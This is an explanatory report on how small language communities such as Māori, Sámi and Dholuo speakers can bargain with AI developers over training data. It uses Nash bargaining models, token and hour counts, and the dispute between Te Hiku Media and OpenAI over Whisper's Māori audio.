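# The bargaining power of small language communities over AI training data

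## Small languages, their data and the companies that train on it

People speak roughly 7,000 languages, and the companies that train AI models have plenty of text and speech in only a small fraction of them. For the rest, developers use whatever is on the public web. Only the speakers can supply some of the missing material, such as a tribal radio station's tape archive or conversations that nobody has recorded yet. A community's bargaining power over such material is its ability to affect whether a developer gets it, on what terms, and what the community receives in return. The language community is everyone who speaks, is relearning or inherits the language, whether or not an organization represents them. This includes many people who could not hold a conversation in the language.

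### How models use text and speech

A corpus is an organised collection of text or recordings in a language. In a parallel corpus each sentence is paired with its translation, and a speech corpus is most useful when each recording has a transcript. Most large text corpora now start from the web. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the largest public corpora was built. The team started with about 7.2 petabytes of web pages that two non-profits, the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, had copied since 2012. Software then extracted the running text from each page, predicted its language, removed near-duplicates and scored the remaining text for quality. The result was 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words, the units that language models process) in almost 200 languages. Every step is technically possible without a speaker's permission.

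Pretraining is the first, large training run on general data. The model gets a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and habits of expression. Speech models can learn in a similar way from untranscribed recordings, by filling in hidden passages of audio. The amount of data matters a great deal at this stage, so a few million words of a small language can have very little influence next to the far larger quantity of English.

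Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training that adapts the model to a task or language. It uses more carefully prepared material, such as questions with good answers, sentences with translations, and recordings with careful transcripts. Someone who knows the language usually has to write or check this material, but a much smaller amount makes a difference than in the earlier training.

Developers also need data that they keep out of training, so that they can test the model on it. For speech recognition the usual test is the word error rate (WER):

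WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says 200 words and the system's transcript gets 12 wrong, drops 5 and inserts 3, the word error rate (WER) is 20 ÷ 200, or 10%. The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit to how many words a system can insert. The measure is crude because it counts a mangled place name and a harmless misspelling equally. In a language that packs a whole phrase into one long word, a single wrong ending makes the entire word count as an error. Calculating the rate also requires a correct transcript for comparison, which takes a competent speaker to produce.

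Judging free-form answers requires more of the speaker. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) argues that checking a model's fluency, accuracy and cultural fit takes deep knowledge of the language, and that for many languages very few people have both the knowledge and the time. In Marivate's account, the shortage of qualified judges holds models back along with the shortage of training data. Marivate works on African language technology and has an interest in this conclusion, but it is unlikely to be badly wrong, because even a developer that has scraped every page in a language still needs a speaker to judge whether its model writes the language well.

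### Why most languages are low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text or transcribed speech to train on, however many speakers it has. In *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, Okorie and Marivate (2024) point out that even languages with millions of speakers can be low-resource, which they blame on colonialism and the present distribution of global power.

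In many places people speak one language at home and write another at school, at work and online. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that 2.2 billion people do not go online at all. *Translation and data ethics* (2026) cites this figure alongside Dignum's observation that communities with little data are almost invisible to the large technology companies, which therefore tend not to cater for them. Because the companies build little for these languages, people have no reason to use them with a machine, and the data stays scarce.

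A language with little digital data may still have many records. Marivate uses Adebara's term "language data flaring" for African material that sits unused in paper archives and inaccessible file formats. The name refers to the gas that oil producers burn off.

Token counts give the plainest measure of how unequal the result is. The HPLT collection sets out to cover as many languages as it can, and English still makes up 55% of it. In FineWeb, a comparable collection from the company Hugging Face, the English share is 78%. HPLT contains about 16 trillion tokens of English and 3.2 billion of Basque, a ratio of 5,000 to one, and Basque is one of the luckier small languages, with a regional government behind it. *MrBERT* (2026), which introduces a family of models for European languages, gives a fuller breakdown of one pretraining mixture. Some of its rows:

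| Pretraining data in *MrBERT* | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| English | 4,121 |
| Spanish | 524 |
| Programming code | 157 |
| Mathematics | 85 |
| Basque | 7.0 |
| Maltese | 1.6 |
| Welsh | 0.95 |
| Irish | 0.64 |
| Occitan | 0.19 |

The model was trained on ninety times as much mathematics as Welsh. Icelandic and the Sámi languages, though European, are not in the full list.

Large general-purpose models can be trained on an even narrower range of languages. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model whose pretraining corpus was 4% multilingual data, spread over about 30 languages, with Romance languages taking half. Its developers found that lower-quality text in other languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, could lower the model's scores in English and Chinese. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of thirteen languages, attributes much of this kind of damage to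 poor data that developers could fix, and reports strong multilingual results from mixtures in which other languages made up under 8% of tokens. Developers therefore have some reason to want clean text in a language, but little reason to add text merely because it exists. They can also rely on cross-lingual transfer, the improvement in one language that comes from training on data in others.

Counts of tools show much the same concentration as counts of tokens. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) cites a survey of 143 digital platforms that found full support for only 33 languages, and places about 2,000 languages in its highest "need for action" category. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counts the models and datasets for each of 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing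 them. It measures the spread with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every language has the same number and approaches 1 if one language has everything. The coefficient was 0.910, and rose to 0.966 when multilingual systems, some of which list hundreds of languages, were left out. This concentration is extreme, although the counts show only that somebody made an effort for a language, and a listed model may be useless.

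Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained only about 30% of the variation in the number of models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Occhini and colleagues found that the decline in the number of models steepens at around the 116th language. Nearly every language above that point is an official language of a state or an international body, a status that brings schools, offices and publishers.

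They also found 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models or tools but seem to have the data or infrastructure to support more. They add that this readiness does not mean the speakers want the technology.

### Māori, Sámi, Icelandic and Dholuo

If official backing matters more than the number of speakers, communities of similar size can have very different bargaining power, and a large community can have less than a small one.

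Māori are an Indigenous people in a state that others control. The New Zealand government suppressed their language, te reo Māori, for decades (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). Efforts to revive it began in the 1970s, and the law now recognises it as a *taonga* (treasure) that belongs to the Māori people.

New Zealand's 2023 census found 213,849 speakers of Māori, up 15% from 185,955 in 2018, according to 1News' *Seven things we learnt about Kiwis from new Census data* (2024). The total is the highest on record and a little over 4% of the population. Stats NZ's *People of Māori descent living in Aotearoa New Zealand* counts 978,246 people of Māori descent, of whom 18.6%, or about 182,000, can hold a conversation in the language. Roughly one speaker in seven therefore has no Māori ancestry, and close to 800,000 people of Māori descent cannot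 converse in it. Any body that wants to speak for "the community" has to decide what to do about both groups.

It is less clear whether the share of Māori who speak the language is growing. RNZ's *Concern over low percentage of Māori speaking te reo* (2024) reports that the share was flat, at 18.4% in 2013 and 18.6% in 2023, while *State of Te Reo Māori* describes it as declining. They may be counting different groups, since the census records Māori descent and Māori ethnicity separately. The census also changed its methods between those years, and Figure.NZ's *Languages that Māori people in New Zealand can speak* reports that only 85.3% of the answers on language came from 2023 forms. Stats NZ took the rest from earlier censuses or estimated them with a statistical model, and it estimated most often for the group of languages that includes te reo. The speaker count is therefore a good approximation,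 but not an exact figure.

The Sámi are an Indigenous people whose homeland runs across Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, so they deal with four governments. They have several languages, the largest with speakers in the low tens of thousands. Among the least-spoken languages, North, Inari and South Sámi have some of the highest model counts on Hugging Face, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to the European Union's long-standing support for minority languages. They contrast this with the United States and Australia, where they class every language other than English as left behind. Both countries have the money and engineers to do better, so those resources are evidently not enough.

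Icelandic has perhaps 400,000 speakers, about twice as many as te reo, and the backing of a state. Parliament, the courts and schools all use Icelandic, and their work routinely produces text. Oepen and colleagues were able to mine some 5.5 million matched pairs of Icelandic and English sentences from the web. Iceland's ministers can also ask a technology company for a meeting and expect to get one.

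Dholuo, the language of the Luo people around Lake Victoria, has about 5 million speakers, more than ten times as many as Icelandic. But Kenya and Tanzania, where most of them live, run their governments and most of their schooling in Swahili and English, as is usual in Africa for languages like Dholuo. By Marivate's count, at least 150 of the continent's 2,144 languages have some form of speech recognition, 64 feature in a major benchmark (a standard test set for comparing models), and 20 are supported by a regional language model. A company might see 5 million potential customers in Dholuo, more than in te reo Māori, but no ministry is responsible for making that case to companies.

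### The parties and the courses open to them

Speakers produce the language and often record and check the data, but they seldom own the resulting corpus. Broadcasters and archives tend to hold the best existing material and know that it may be worth money. Okorie and Marivate report that when researchers asked South Africa's public broadcaster for language data, it replied that models trained on the data could make money and that licensing had to come first. Universities and research networks turn raw material into usable datasets and generally want to publish them. The largest such network in Africa, Masakhane, has more than 2,000 researchers. Funders pay for the work and can attach conditions. Governments set language policy, hold large amounts of official text and write the law. Developers range from large technology companies to local start-ups and volunteer groups, some of whose members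 speak the language.

These interests conflict even among people who wish the language well. In one project that Okorie and Marivate describe, volunteers in East Africa donated voice recordings, and the resulting dataset was released under a licence that permits commercial use. A company could use the dataset to build a product and sell it to the volunteers. Legal control can also lie with someone outside the language community. JW300, a collection of religious translations in more than 300 languages, was a main source of data for work on African languages until its copyright holder, one such outsider, withdrew it without giving the speakers a say.

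A community that does control some material, or a body acting for it, can take one of four courses:

- It can refuse, keeping its texts and recordings to itself and leaving developers to manage with what they find elsewhere.
- It can share openly, under a standard licence such as Creative Commons' CC0 or CC BY that lets anyone reuse the material, in the hope that useful tools follow.
- It can license on conditions, limiting who may use the data or for what, or asking for something in return.
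- It can build its own tools, and so depend less on whether an outside developer ever takes an interest.

Communities can build their own language tools and set the terms for using them. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that the tribes of New Zealand's far north set up more than 30 years ago, has built Māori language software that outsiders can use only if they sign a Kaitiakitanga (stewardship) licence. The licence is based on Māori custom and on Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about or from them. In Ghana, the developers of the Khaya translation app charge for access to some of their tools and also contribute to open resources that any researcher can use.

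## What determines the price and terms a community can get

The terms a community can get depend on how well each side would do without a deal, which economists call its outside option. A developer has little reason to pay if it can ship a decent product anyway, and a community that can build its own tools has little reason to accept a poor offer.

### A simple bargaining model

The usual way to turn outside options into a price comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which considers two parties who can both gain by cooperating. Nash assumed that both are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each knows exactly what the other wants. With a few technical conditions added, he proved that they will settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, where each gain is the improvement on having no deal.

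Applying this to data takes two quantities. D is the data's marginal value, which is how much better off the developer is with the community's data than with everything else it can obtain. The community's reservation price, r, is the least it would accept. It covers whatever the community gives up by sharing, such as income from its own tools or protection against misuse. At a price p the developer gains D − p and the community gains p − r. The product of the two is largest when p lies halfway between r and D:

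p = r + (D − r) ÷ 2

Each side then gains the same amount. If D is smaller than r, no price suits both and they make no deal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speech product is worth 10 to its developer with the community's data and 4 without it, so D is 6. If r is 2, the price is 4. If cross-lingual transfer then raises the product's value without the data to 8, D and the price both fall to 2, and the community only just recovers what it gave up. But transfer can also make the community's own tool cheaper to build. The community would then lose more by handing the data to a competitor, so r might rise to 3, and there would be no deal because r would exceed D.

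| Invented case | Value with the data | Value without | D | r | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Transfer helps only the developer | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transfer helps only the community | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Transfer helps both | 10 | 8 | 2 | 3 | No deal |

Which row comes closest for a real language depends on how much transfer actually achieves there, and that varies by language and task.

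The equal split is an assumption, and it is generous to the community when a volunteer committee faces a company's lawyers. Other models give one side more power. *Selling Training Data* (2026) gives it to the seller, a single supplier that offers a menu of datasets, each with its own price, to a buyer that already has some data. The paper cites a classical finding that a seller of several goods can do better than posting one price for the whole bundle. A community could apply this by pricing a small set of test recordings separately from a full radio archive.

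*Multi-Party Data Pricing for Complex Data Trading Markets* (2025) simulates haggling among four sellers and four buyers. It recommends that a seller who is the only holder of a category of data consider setting a higher reserve price (the paper's equivalent of r) or offering more categories. This is good advice only until r passes D, and the seller usually doesn't know D.

### When someone else can sell the same thing

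Suppose two radio stations hold similar archives of the same dialect, and either archive would raise the product's value from 4 to 10. Once the developer has one, the other adds nothing. Each station has an r of 2. If one asks for 4, the other can offer 3.5, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price is barely above 2. If they negotiate through a single body, the developer can't get a lower offer from the other station, so the price goes back to 4 and the stations can share the gain.

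Selling jointly earns two groups less if their holdings are useful mainly in combination. Suppose one group has recordings and the other has the transcripts. Either alone adds 2, both together add 6, and each group has an r of 1. Selling jointly, they get 2 + (6 − 2) ÷ 2, or 4. Selling separately, each can bargain over the 4 that its half adds once the buyer has the other half, so each gets 1 + (4 − 1) ÷ 2, or 2.5, and the total is 5. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, found the same pattern in a model of one firm and two groups of workers, who organised together when the firm could substitute one group for the other and separately when it needed both. Recordings of everyday speech in the same language mostly substitute for one another, so most communities have more to gain from selling together.

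It is hard for a community to withhold its language data collectively, because any fluent speaker with a microphone can sell recordings. Legal Tech Roles' job advertisement *Māori Language Specialist* offers freelancers $8 to $65 an hour, without benefits, to help train AI. A speaker who turns the work down loses the pay and protects very little if others accept it. People also disagree about who may object. Taiuru, a Māori writer on data, argues that Te Hiku Media had a conflict of interest when it spoke out about the language-services company Lionbridge.

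Economists have a formal account of how far prices can fall in this way. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, modelled a platform that buys personal data from people who resemble one another, so that each person's data also reveals something about the rest. They call this effect a data externality. The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, which means that a seller never gets more than r. But r itself falls as others sell, because a person about whom the platform already knows a good deal has less privacy left to protect. The price is

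p = v × (σ² − L)² ÷ (σ² + 1 − L)

Here v is the value the person puts on privacy, σ² is the variance of the trait the platform wants to predict, and L is how much other people's data has already revealed about that trait. When σ² is 1, the price is half of v if nobody else has sold their data. It falls to a sixth of v if one other person with exactly the same trait has sold, which makes L 0.5, and to under 1% of v if nine such people have. Buying from two people can cost the platform less in total than buying from one if the correlation between their traits is above about 0.85.

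Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that a seller's price never rises when more people share. The harm is greatest when people who care a lot about privacy resemble people who don't. Those who care a lot can refuse to sell and be exposed anyway, or sell at a low price. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, studied a broker that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer. The broker pays each consumer only for what her data adds to everybody else's. As the number of consumers grows, each payment shrinks towards zero and the total stays below a fixed ceiling, while the broker's revenue grows in proportion to the number of consumers. The broker can also "divide and conquer" by approaching people in turn, making each offer conditional on acceptance of the earlier ones. The first person gets full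 compensation for her loss, and each later person gets less.

The result depends on the broker pooling data anonymously. If the broker passes on individual identities and people's tastes differ, the payment to each person stays above zero however large the market gets, because each consumer is the only seller of information about her own particular tastes.

Both papers are about consumers and privacy, so they apply to languages only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close. Speakers share a grammar and most of a vocabulary, so a developer can learn a lot about how the others talk from a recording of one of them. The price of ordinary conversation should therefore fall quickly. Material that few others could supply, such as a rare dialect, the pronunciation of old place names or an elder's stories, keeps its price, but it may also be what the community least wants to part with.

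### Withholding data, redirecting it and bargaining together

Speakers have little bargaining power when they sell their data one by one, but they could also act as a group. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines data leverage as the power people have because computing technologies depend on data they generate. It describes three ways to use this power: people can withhold or delete data (a data strike), supply misleading data to make a system worse (data poisoning), or give their data to a competitor they prefer (conscious data contribution).

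The effect of a data strike depends on how much data the company already has. Each additional example usually improves a model by less than the one before, so a company with billions of users will barely notice a small group leaving. But a developer may have so little data in a low-resource language that losing a few hundred hours would matter. Even then, the strike would damage only the product in that language. As Vincent and colleagues note, a data strike nearly always harms the strikers most, and here they are the only people who want the product.

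Diminishing returns favour contributors. *Data Leverage* cites an estimate that about 20% of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of the best achievable performance. The figure comes from research on other kinds of systems, so it isn't a reliable basis for planning a speech recogniser. The reasoning still applies, because a modest number of committed speakers can help a small local tool far more than their absence would hurt a large company. Building up the local tool also improves the speakers' outside option, which raises r.

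Poisoning training data with false material looks like a bad idea for a small language community. It may be illegal, and a company that detects the false material can delete it. If the material gets into a public corpus, it also harms learners and the community's own engineers.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that competition pushes the price of a dataset towards zero unless something limits the supply, because copying it costs almost nothing. They propose that producers of information, including geographic and religious communities, pool it under trusted representatives who negotiate with AI companies. The representatives would release it selectively instead of keeping everything private or making everything public. One variant is an open licence that excludes only the market leaders.

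The paper identifies competition law as the largest obstacle, because an agreement among sellers on what to charge can look like a cartel. It calls on regulators to publish rules making clear that such ventures are lawful. The paper is a call to action and does not test whether pooling raises prices. The bargaining model supports pooling where members hold similar data and can keep each other from selling separately, but the second condition is hard to meet.

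The legal scholar Matthew Sag disagrees, writing in ProMarket that "Licensing does not scale." His claim concerns models trained on trillions of tokens from the public web, and he is probably right that nobody could negotiate with every owner of that text. His objection is much weaker for a deal over one broadcaster's transcribed archive, because the developer negotiates with only one party. Even then, the cost of negotiating can easily exceed the value of a small corpus.

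### Unique data in a small market

A community may be the only possible source of its data and still get very little. Other sellers can't undercut it, but that doesn't raise D, which can't exceed what the developer expects to gain from the better product.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a language has 200,000 speakers, most of whom also speak English and would use the product in English if they had to. Supporting the language wins 20,000 extra customers worth $5 a year each, or $100,000 a year in total. If preparing the data, testing the model and maintaining the service cost $90,000 a year, D is only $10,000, however rare the recordings are. With 5 million speakers and the same proportions, the extra revenue would be $2.5 million a year. The costs would rise much less, because building a speech recogniser takes roughly the same work for a large language as for a small one. Dholuo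 ought to have this advantage over te reo Māori, although Dholuo speakers may have less money to spend.

The best-known data deals have gone to owners of very large collections. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists agreements with the publisher Axel Springer and the image library Shutterstock, and a $60 million deal between Google and the discussion site Reddit. In the news market, Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes Indigenous media, non-English publishers and local newspapers as "effectively absent" from AI licensing. It recommends collective licensing and sectoral bargaining, in which a whole industry negotiates at once.

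Sales to speakers are only one part of D, and for a small language they may be the smallest part. Suppose a developer is bidding for a government contract that would bring $1 million in profit, and supporting the language would raise its chance of winning from 40% to 60%. That support is then worth $200,000 in expected profit, twenty times the D from ordinary customers. A state that requires its language in schools and public offices creates this kind of value even if its population is small, which fits the finding by Occhini and colleagues that languages with official status tend to have more models.

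Permission and reputation can work the same way. A developer may want an official language body to approve its spelling and vocabulary, or want to announce a product alongside the speakers rather than over their protests. Brookings counts "civic legitimacy" among journalism's contributions to AI beyond the text itself, and a language body may have more of it to offer than a newspaper does. Public criticism makes it riskier to go ahead without approval. But approval can have competing suppliers too. If three organizations can each plausibly speak for the community, a company can go to the least demanding one.

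### Terms other than money

A small D limits how much money a community can get, but the community can still do well on terms it values more than they cost the developer. Nash illustrated the point with two boys, Bill and Jack, who have no money and swap belongings. Jack's pen is worth 1 to Jack and 10 to Bill, so it goes to Bill in the best swap, which leaves both boys better off. Attribution may be similar, since naming the people whose speech trained a model costs the developer almost nothing, and those people may care about it a great deal.

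A veto over new uses costs the developer more, but it can still leave both sides better off. In the starting example, D was 6, r was 2 and each side gained 2. Suppose the community may forbid any use outside an agreed speech tool. D falls to 5 because the developer loses some flexibility, and r falls to 0.5 because the community has much less to fear. The price drops from 4 to 2.75, but each side now gains 2.25. A community that compared only the prices would choose the worse deal. The same kind of limit can also make a deal possible when r would otherwise be above D.

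Quality review is even easier to agree on, because corrections from competent speakers improve the developer's product. RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, published conditions for a project involving Te Hiku Media. They forbid any rebroadcast or reuse of the *taonga* beyond what the parties agreed. They also provide for a review of whether the tools have got better at handling dialect and transcribing accurately, especially names that people no longer use. In their 2025 paper, Vincent and colleagues add reporting requirements and future payments to the terms worth negotiating.

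A community has most of its leverage before it hands over its data, so the timing of these benefits matters. For Māori Language Week in 2017, the Māori Language Commission, Vodafone and Google ran a campaign that gathered more than 67,000 place names to help develop a pronunciation app. According to Waatea News' *Māori beat Google at machine learning* (2022), Google eventually told its partners that it could not deliver because its voice platform could not recognise te reo Māori. By then the names had been collected. A safer agreement would release the data in stages as the developer delivers, or require a payment if the promised tool never appears.

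### Where the model breaks down

The bargaining model assumes that each side knows what the other stands to gain. Measuring D in practice means training an AI model with the data and again without it, which usually only the developer can afford. Even the developer cannot do this before seeing the data, and a community that shows everything in advance has given away what it was selling. If the community guesses that D is 12 when it is 6, it may hold out for 7 and lose a deal that would have helped both sides. A small sample, enough for a trial but too little to build a product, would partly solve this problem.

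Nash's model also leaves out taking without asking, because he limited it to cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. A developer that copies a community's website affects the community's well-being without its consent, and also lowers D for whatever the community has left to sell. The model also treats the community as one person with one r, although a learner who wants a good app tomorrow and an elder who recorded sacred stories could have very different values of r.

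Bargaining over price fails most seriously when people do not regard their language as something to sell. Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* recounts how Te Hiku Media refused when technology companies tried to buy the rights to its Māori language data. Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku recalled that the older generation had been beaten for speaking the language and said, "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service."

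Representing this in the model as a very large r would misdescribe it. Nash assumed that a person can rank any two outcomes, and that for any outcome between a better one and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. Someone who holds that no payment could make up for even a small risk of losing control of the language rejects the second assumption, so r does not exist for them.

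A community may also have nobody with the authority to sell its data. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a workshop by the Māori technologist Amber Craig. In the frameworks Craig explores, information is a living *taonga* with *mauri* (life force), *whakapapa* (genealogy) and *tapu* (sacredness), and people are its stewards rather than its owners. A higher offer will not persuade stewards who think they are looking after something for their grandchildren, and they may take it as a sign that the buyer has misunderstood. They can still agree to particular uses, as Te Hiku does through its licence.

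## What developers already hold, and how good it is

Developers can get text and speech in hundreds of small languages without asking any speaker. D, the marginal value of a community's own data, includes only what that data adds to this free supply. Published counts of tokens and hours make the supply look bigger than it is, sometimes by a lot.

### Material that needs no deal

Most of the text developers already hold comes from web crawls. FineWeb2, a multilingual dataset that Hugging Face released in December 2024, covers more than 1,000 languages. For many of the smallest languages, much of the text comes from Bible translations and Wikipedia, because people have put little else online.

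The Bible is unusually convenient for training. Verse numbers match each passage with the same passage in English, which gives developers a ready-made parallel corpus, and religious organisations have recorded readings in over a thousand languages. Meta built its Massively Multilingual Speech models (MMS, 2023) largely on recordings of the New Testament, averaging about 32 hours for each of some 1,100 languages. A recogniser can learn a language's sounds from these readings, but they don't include spontaneous conversation or everyday material such as bus timetables. The translator may also not have been a native speaker. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues point out in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a 2024 paper from Te Hiku Media, that non-native speakers wrote most of the early texts in many Indigenous languages.

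Governments publish laws, debates and forms, often in two languages side by side. These sources mainly help the languages that governments use. VoxPopuli, a speech corpus made from European Parliament recordings, has transcripts in about 15 languages, each official in some member state. Government sources contain very little Dholuo.

The richest supply of speech data is captioned online video and audio. Uploaders often give the platform broad rights over their recordings, which is one reason Te Hiku avoided the big platforms. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Te Hiku built its own platform, Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"), which around 20 Māori radio stations now use. This lets the stations keep their own archives off YouTube, but they can't control what other people upload there.

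The most detailed public count of such audio comes from OpenAI. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) describes how the company trained its speech model Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web and the text that accompanied it. About 438,000 of those hours were English. The table shows how much audio the company had for some smaller languages, and the word error rate of Whisper large-v2 on FLEURS, a Google test set of sentences read aloud in 102 languages.

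| Language | Hours with text in the same language | Hours with English text | Error rate on FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 73 | 8,263 | 33.0% |
| Icelandic | 16 | 84 | 38.2% |
| Maltese | 1.1 | 41 | 76.6% |
| Māori | none listed | 1,381 | 38.5% |
| Yoruba | none listed | 432 | 94.8% |
| Occitan | none listed | 49 | 75.3% |
| Hawaiian | none listed | 338 | not in FLEURS |
| Faroese | none listed | 46 | not in FLEURS |

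English, for comparison, had an error rate of 4.2%.

Across languages, the number of transcribed hours predicted accuracy well. The error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in hours, or fell by about 16% for each doubling. On that trend, a developer with 16 hours of Icelandic could halve its error rate by adding 240 more, while one with 11,100 hours of Spanish would need another 166,500. A modest radio archive can therefore be valuable to a developer that has very little data. However, the trend comes from comparing different languages, not from adding data to one of them, and Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean all did much worse than it predicts. It is therefore not a sound basis for setting a price.

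### How English audio became "Welsh"

Developers use software, rather than human listeners, to identify the languages in audio collections as large as 680,000 hours. The software's mistakes affect small languages most.

Even very accurate language-identification software can produce a small-language corpus that is mostly English. Suppose a crawl contains 10 billion English pages and 10,000 pages in a small language, and the software wrongly assigns one English page in 100,000 to the small language. It classifies 99.999% of English pages correctly, but it still adds 100,000 of them to the 10,000 real pages, so the resulting corpus is 91% English. A developer can clean this up by setting a higher confidence threshold for accepting pages, but that also removes real pages, and those in unusual dialects are likely to go first.

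*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* reports that most of Whisper's supposed Welsh translation data was really English. OpenAI sorted its material by comparing the language of the audio with the language of the text. It used matching pairs as examples of transcription, and pairs of non-English audio and English text as examples of translation. Its software mistook some English audio for Welsh, so thousands of hours of English audio with English captions were classed as translation from Welsh. The error lifted Welsh to fourth place among all languages for translation data, ahead of French, Spanish and Russian. OpenAI's team noticed because Whisper translated Welsh so badly, scoring 13 against 32 for French on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation overlaps with a reference.

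Sending just 1% of the English audio to the wrong place would be enough to cause this.

All 1,381 hours labelled Māori are also in the translation group, and Whisper's list of transcription data includes no Māori. The Māori hours equal about a third of 1% of the English ones, so a small labelling error could in principle account for all of them. The paper describes an inspection only of the Welsh data. The same group has 1,614 hours of Latin, a surprisingly large amount of captioned speech for a language with no native speakers.

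Some of the 1,381 hours of audio labelled as Māori must be Māori, because Whisper transcribes most Māori words correctly. Its translation score for Māori, 10.2, is also close to the 9.2 it gets for Tamil with a similar number of hours, so Māori does not stand out as Welsh did. But the translation score is weak evidence that the labels are right, because the number of hours explained only 24% of the variation in translation scores, compared with 83% for transcription, and OpenAI suspected that mislabelled audio was part of the cause. The 1,381 hours are best treated as an upper limit on the amount of real Māori audio.

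### The dispute over Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper on 21 September 2022 as a model anyone could download. People at Te Hiku Media who had spent years recording and transcribing te reo Māori soon noticed that its training data included 1,381 hours of the language.

Four of them replied on the blog of Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project. In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that could transcribe so many languages had drawn so little comment when image generators were facing loud criticism for using artists' work. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted their main questions on his link blog. They asked where the makers of Whisper and FLEURS had found their Indigenous data, who had let them use it, and what right they had to build something new from it and release it to everyone.

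*OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Best of AI's summary of the post, says that Te Hiku also fine-tuned Whisper for te reo Māori and New Zealand English, using data it manages under its Kaitiakitanga licence. The fine-tuned version made far fewer errors, added punctuation, and produced transcripts closer to what people had said. Te Hiku still said it would not put such a model into production, because of the ethical problems with the data and the harm that outsiders' tools might do to Indigenous languages. Duncan and colleagues say that data sovereignty obliges them to use data collected with proper permission, and they trained their own model from scratch.

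The experiment strengthened the case for communities' bargaining power by showing that their data could still improve a model trained on 680,000 hours, so D was well above zero. But it also showed that Te Hiku could have had a better tool straight away for the price of the computing time. Te Hiku turned that tool down, and few communities have the engineers to make such a refusal practical, which weakens their position.

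Context covered the story the following April in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, which reported that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told the outlet that generative AI could "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages, but he objected to who was doing it and how they got the data. He said Māori should decide whether Apple's voice assistant Siri speaks their language.

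In a later Hugging Face discussion, *Māori language governance & removal*, a user called mmitchell asked whether the models had learned from te reo Māori and proposed retraining them without it. Sanchit Gandhi of Hugging Face confirmed that the multilingual versions had, and that OpenAI had scraped the Māori audio from the web like the rest of the audio. He added that only OpenAI could retrain the models because only it had the dataset. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku replied that his side wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, and did not want access to it.

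OpenAI has since disclosed totals for its training audio, but they do not identify any broadcaster or website. It trained the next version, large-v3, on 1 million hours of captioned web audio and another 4 million hours that large-v2 had transcribed. If the 4 million hours included any Māori, large-v3 learned from transcripts by a model that got more than a third of the Māori words wrong on FLEURS.

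The missing list matters for bargaining as well as for ethics, because a station that knew OpenAI already had half its archive would ask for different terms from one that knew OpenAI had none of it. At present only the developer can find out how much it holds, and given the mislabelled Welsh, it may not know either.

### What the standard test contains

Most public claims about how well a model handles spoken Māori rest on the FLEURS speech test. Its sentences come from FLoRes-101, a set of 3,001 English Wikipedia sentences professionally translated into 101 other languages. For FLEURS, people read 2,009 of them aloud. Because every language has the same sentences, a developer can compare a hundred languages in one table, which largely explains why the test is popular.

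Duncan and colleagues went through the Māori part as they would mark the work of a language student. The student did badly.

Only four people seem to have read the sentences aloud, and two of them pronounced the language poorly. Some readers did not follow the text exactly. In one sentence about a teacher who wants students at her side, the reader says *haehae* (to slash) where the text has *hiahia* (to want). The written Māori has mistakes typical of a learner translating word for word from English. It misuses the particles *i*, *ki* and *mō*, puts macrons (the bars that mark long vowels) where they don't belong, as in *Ēngari* for *engari*, and describes heavy traffic as *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight.

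It contains almost no Māori content. It mentions Māori people four times, each time in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

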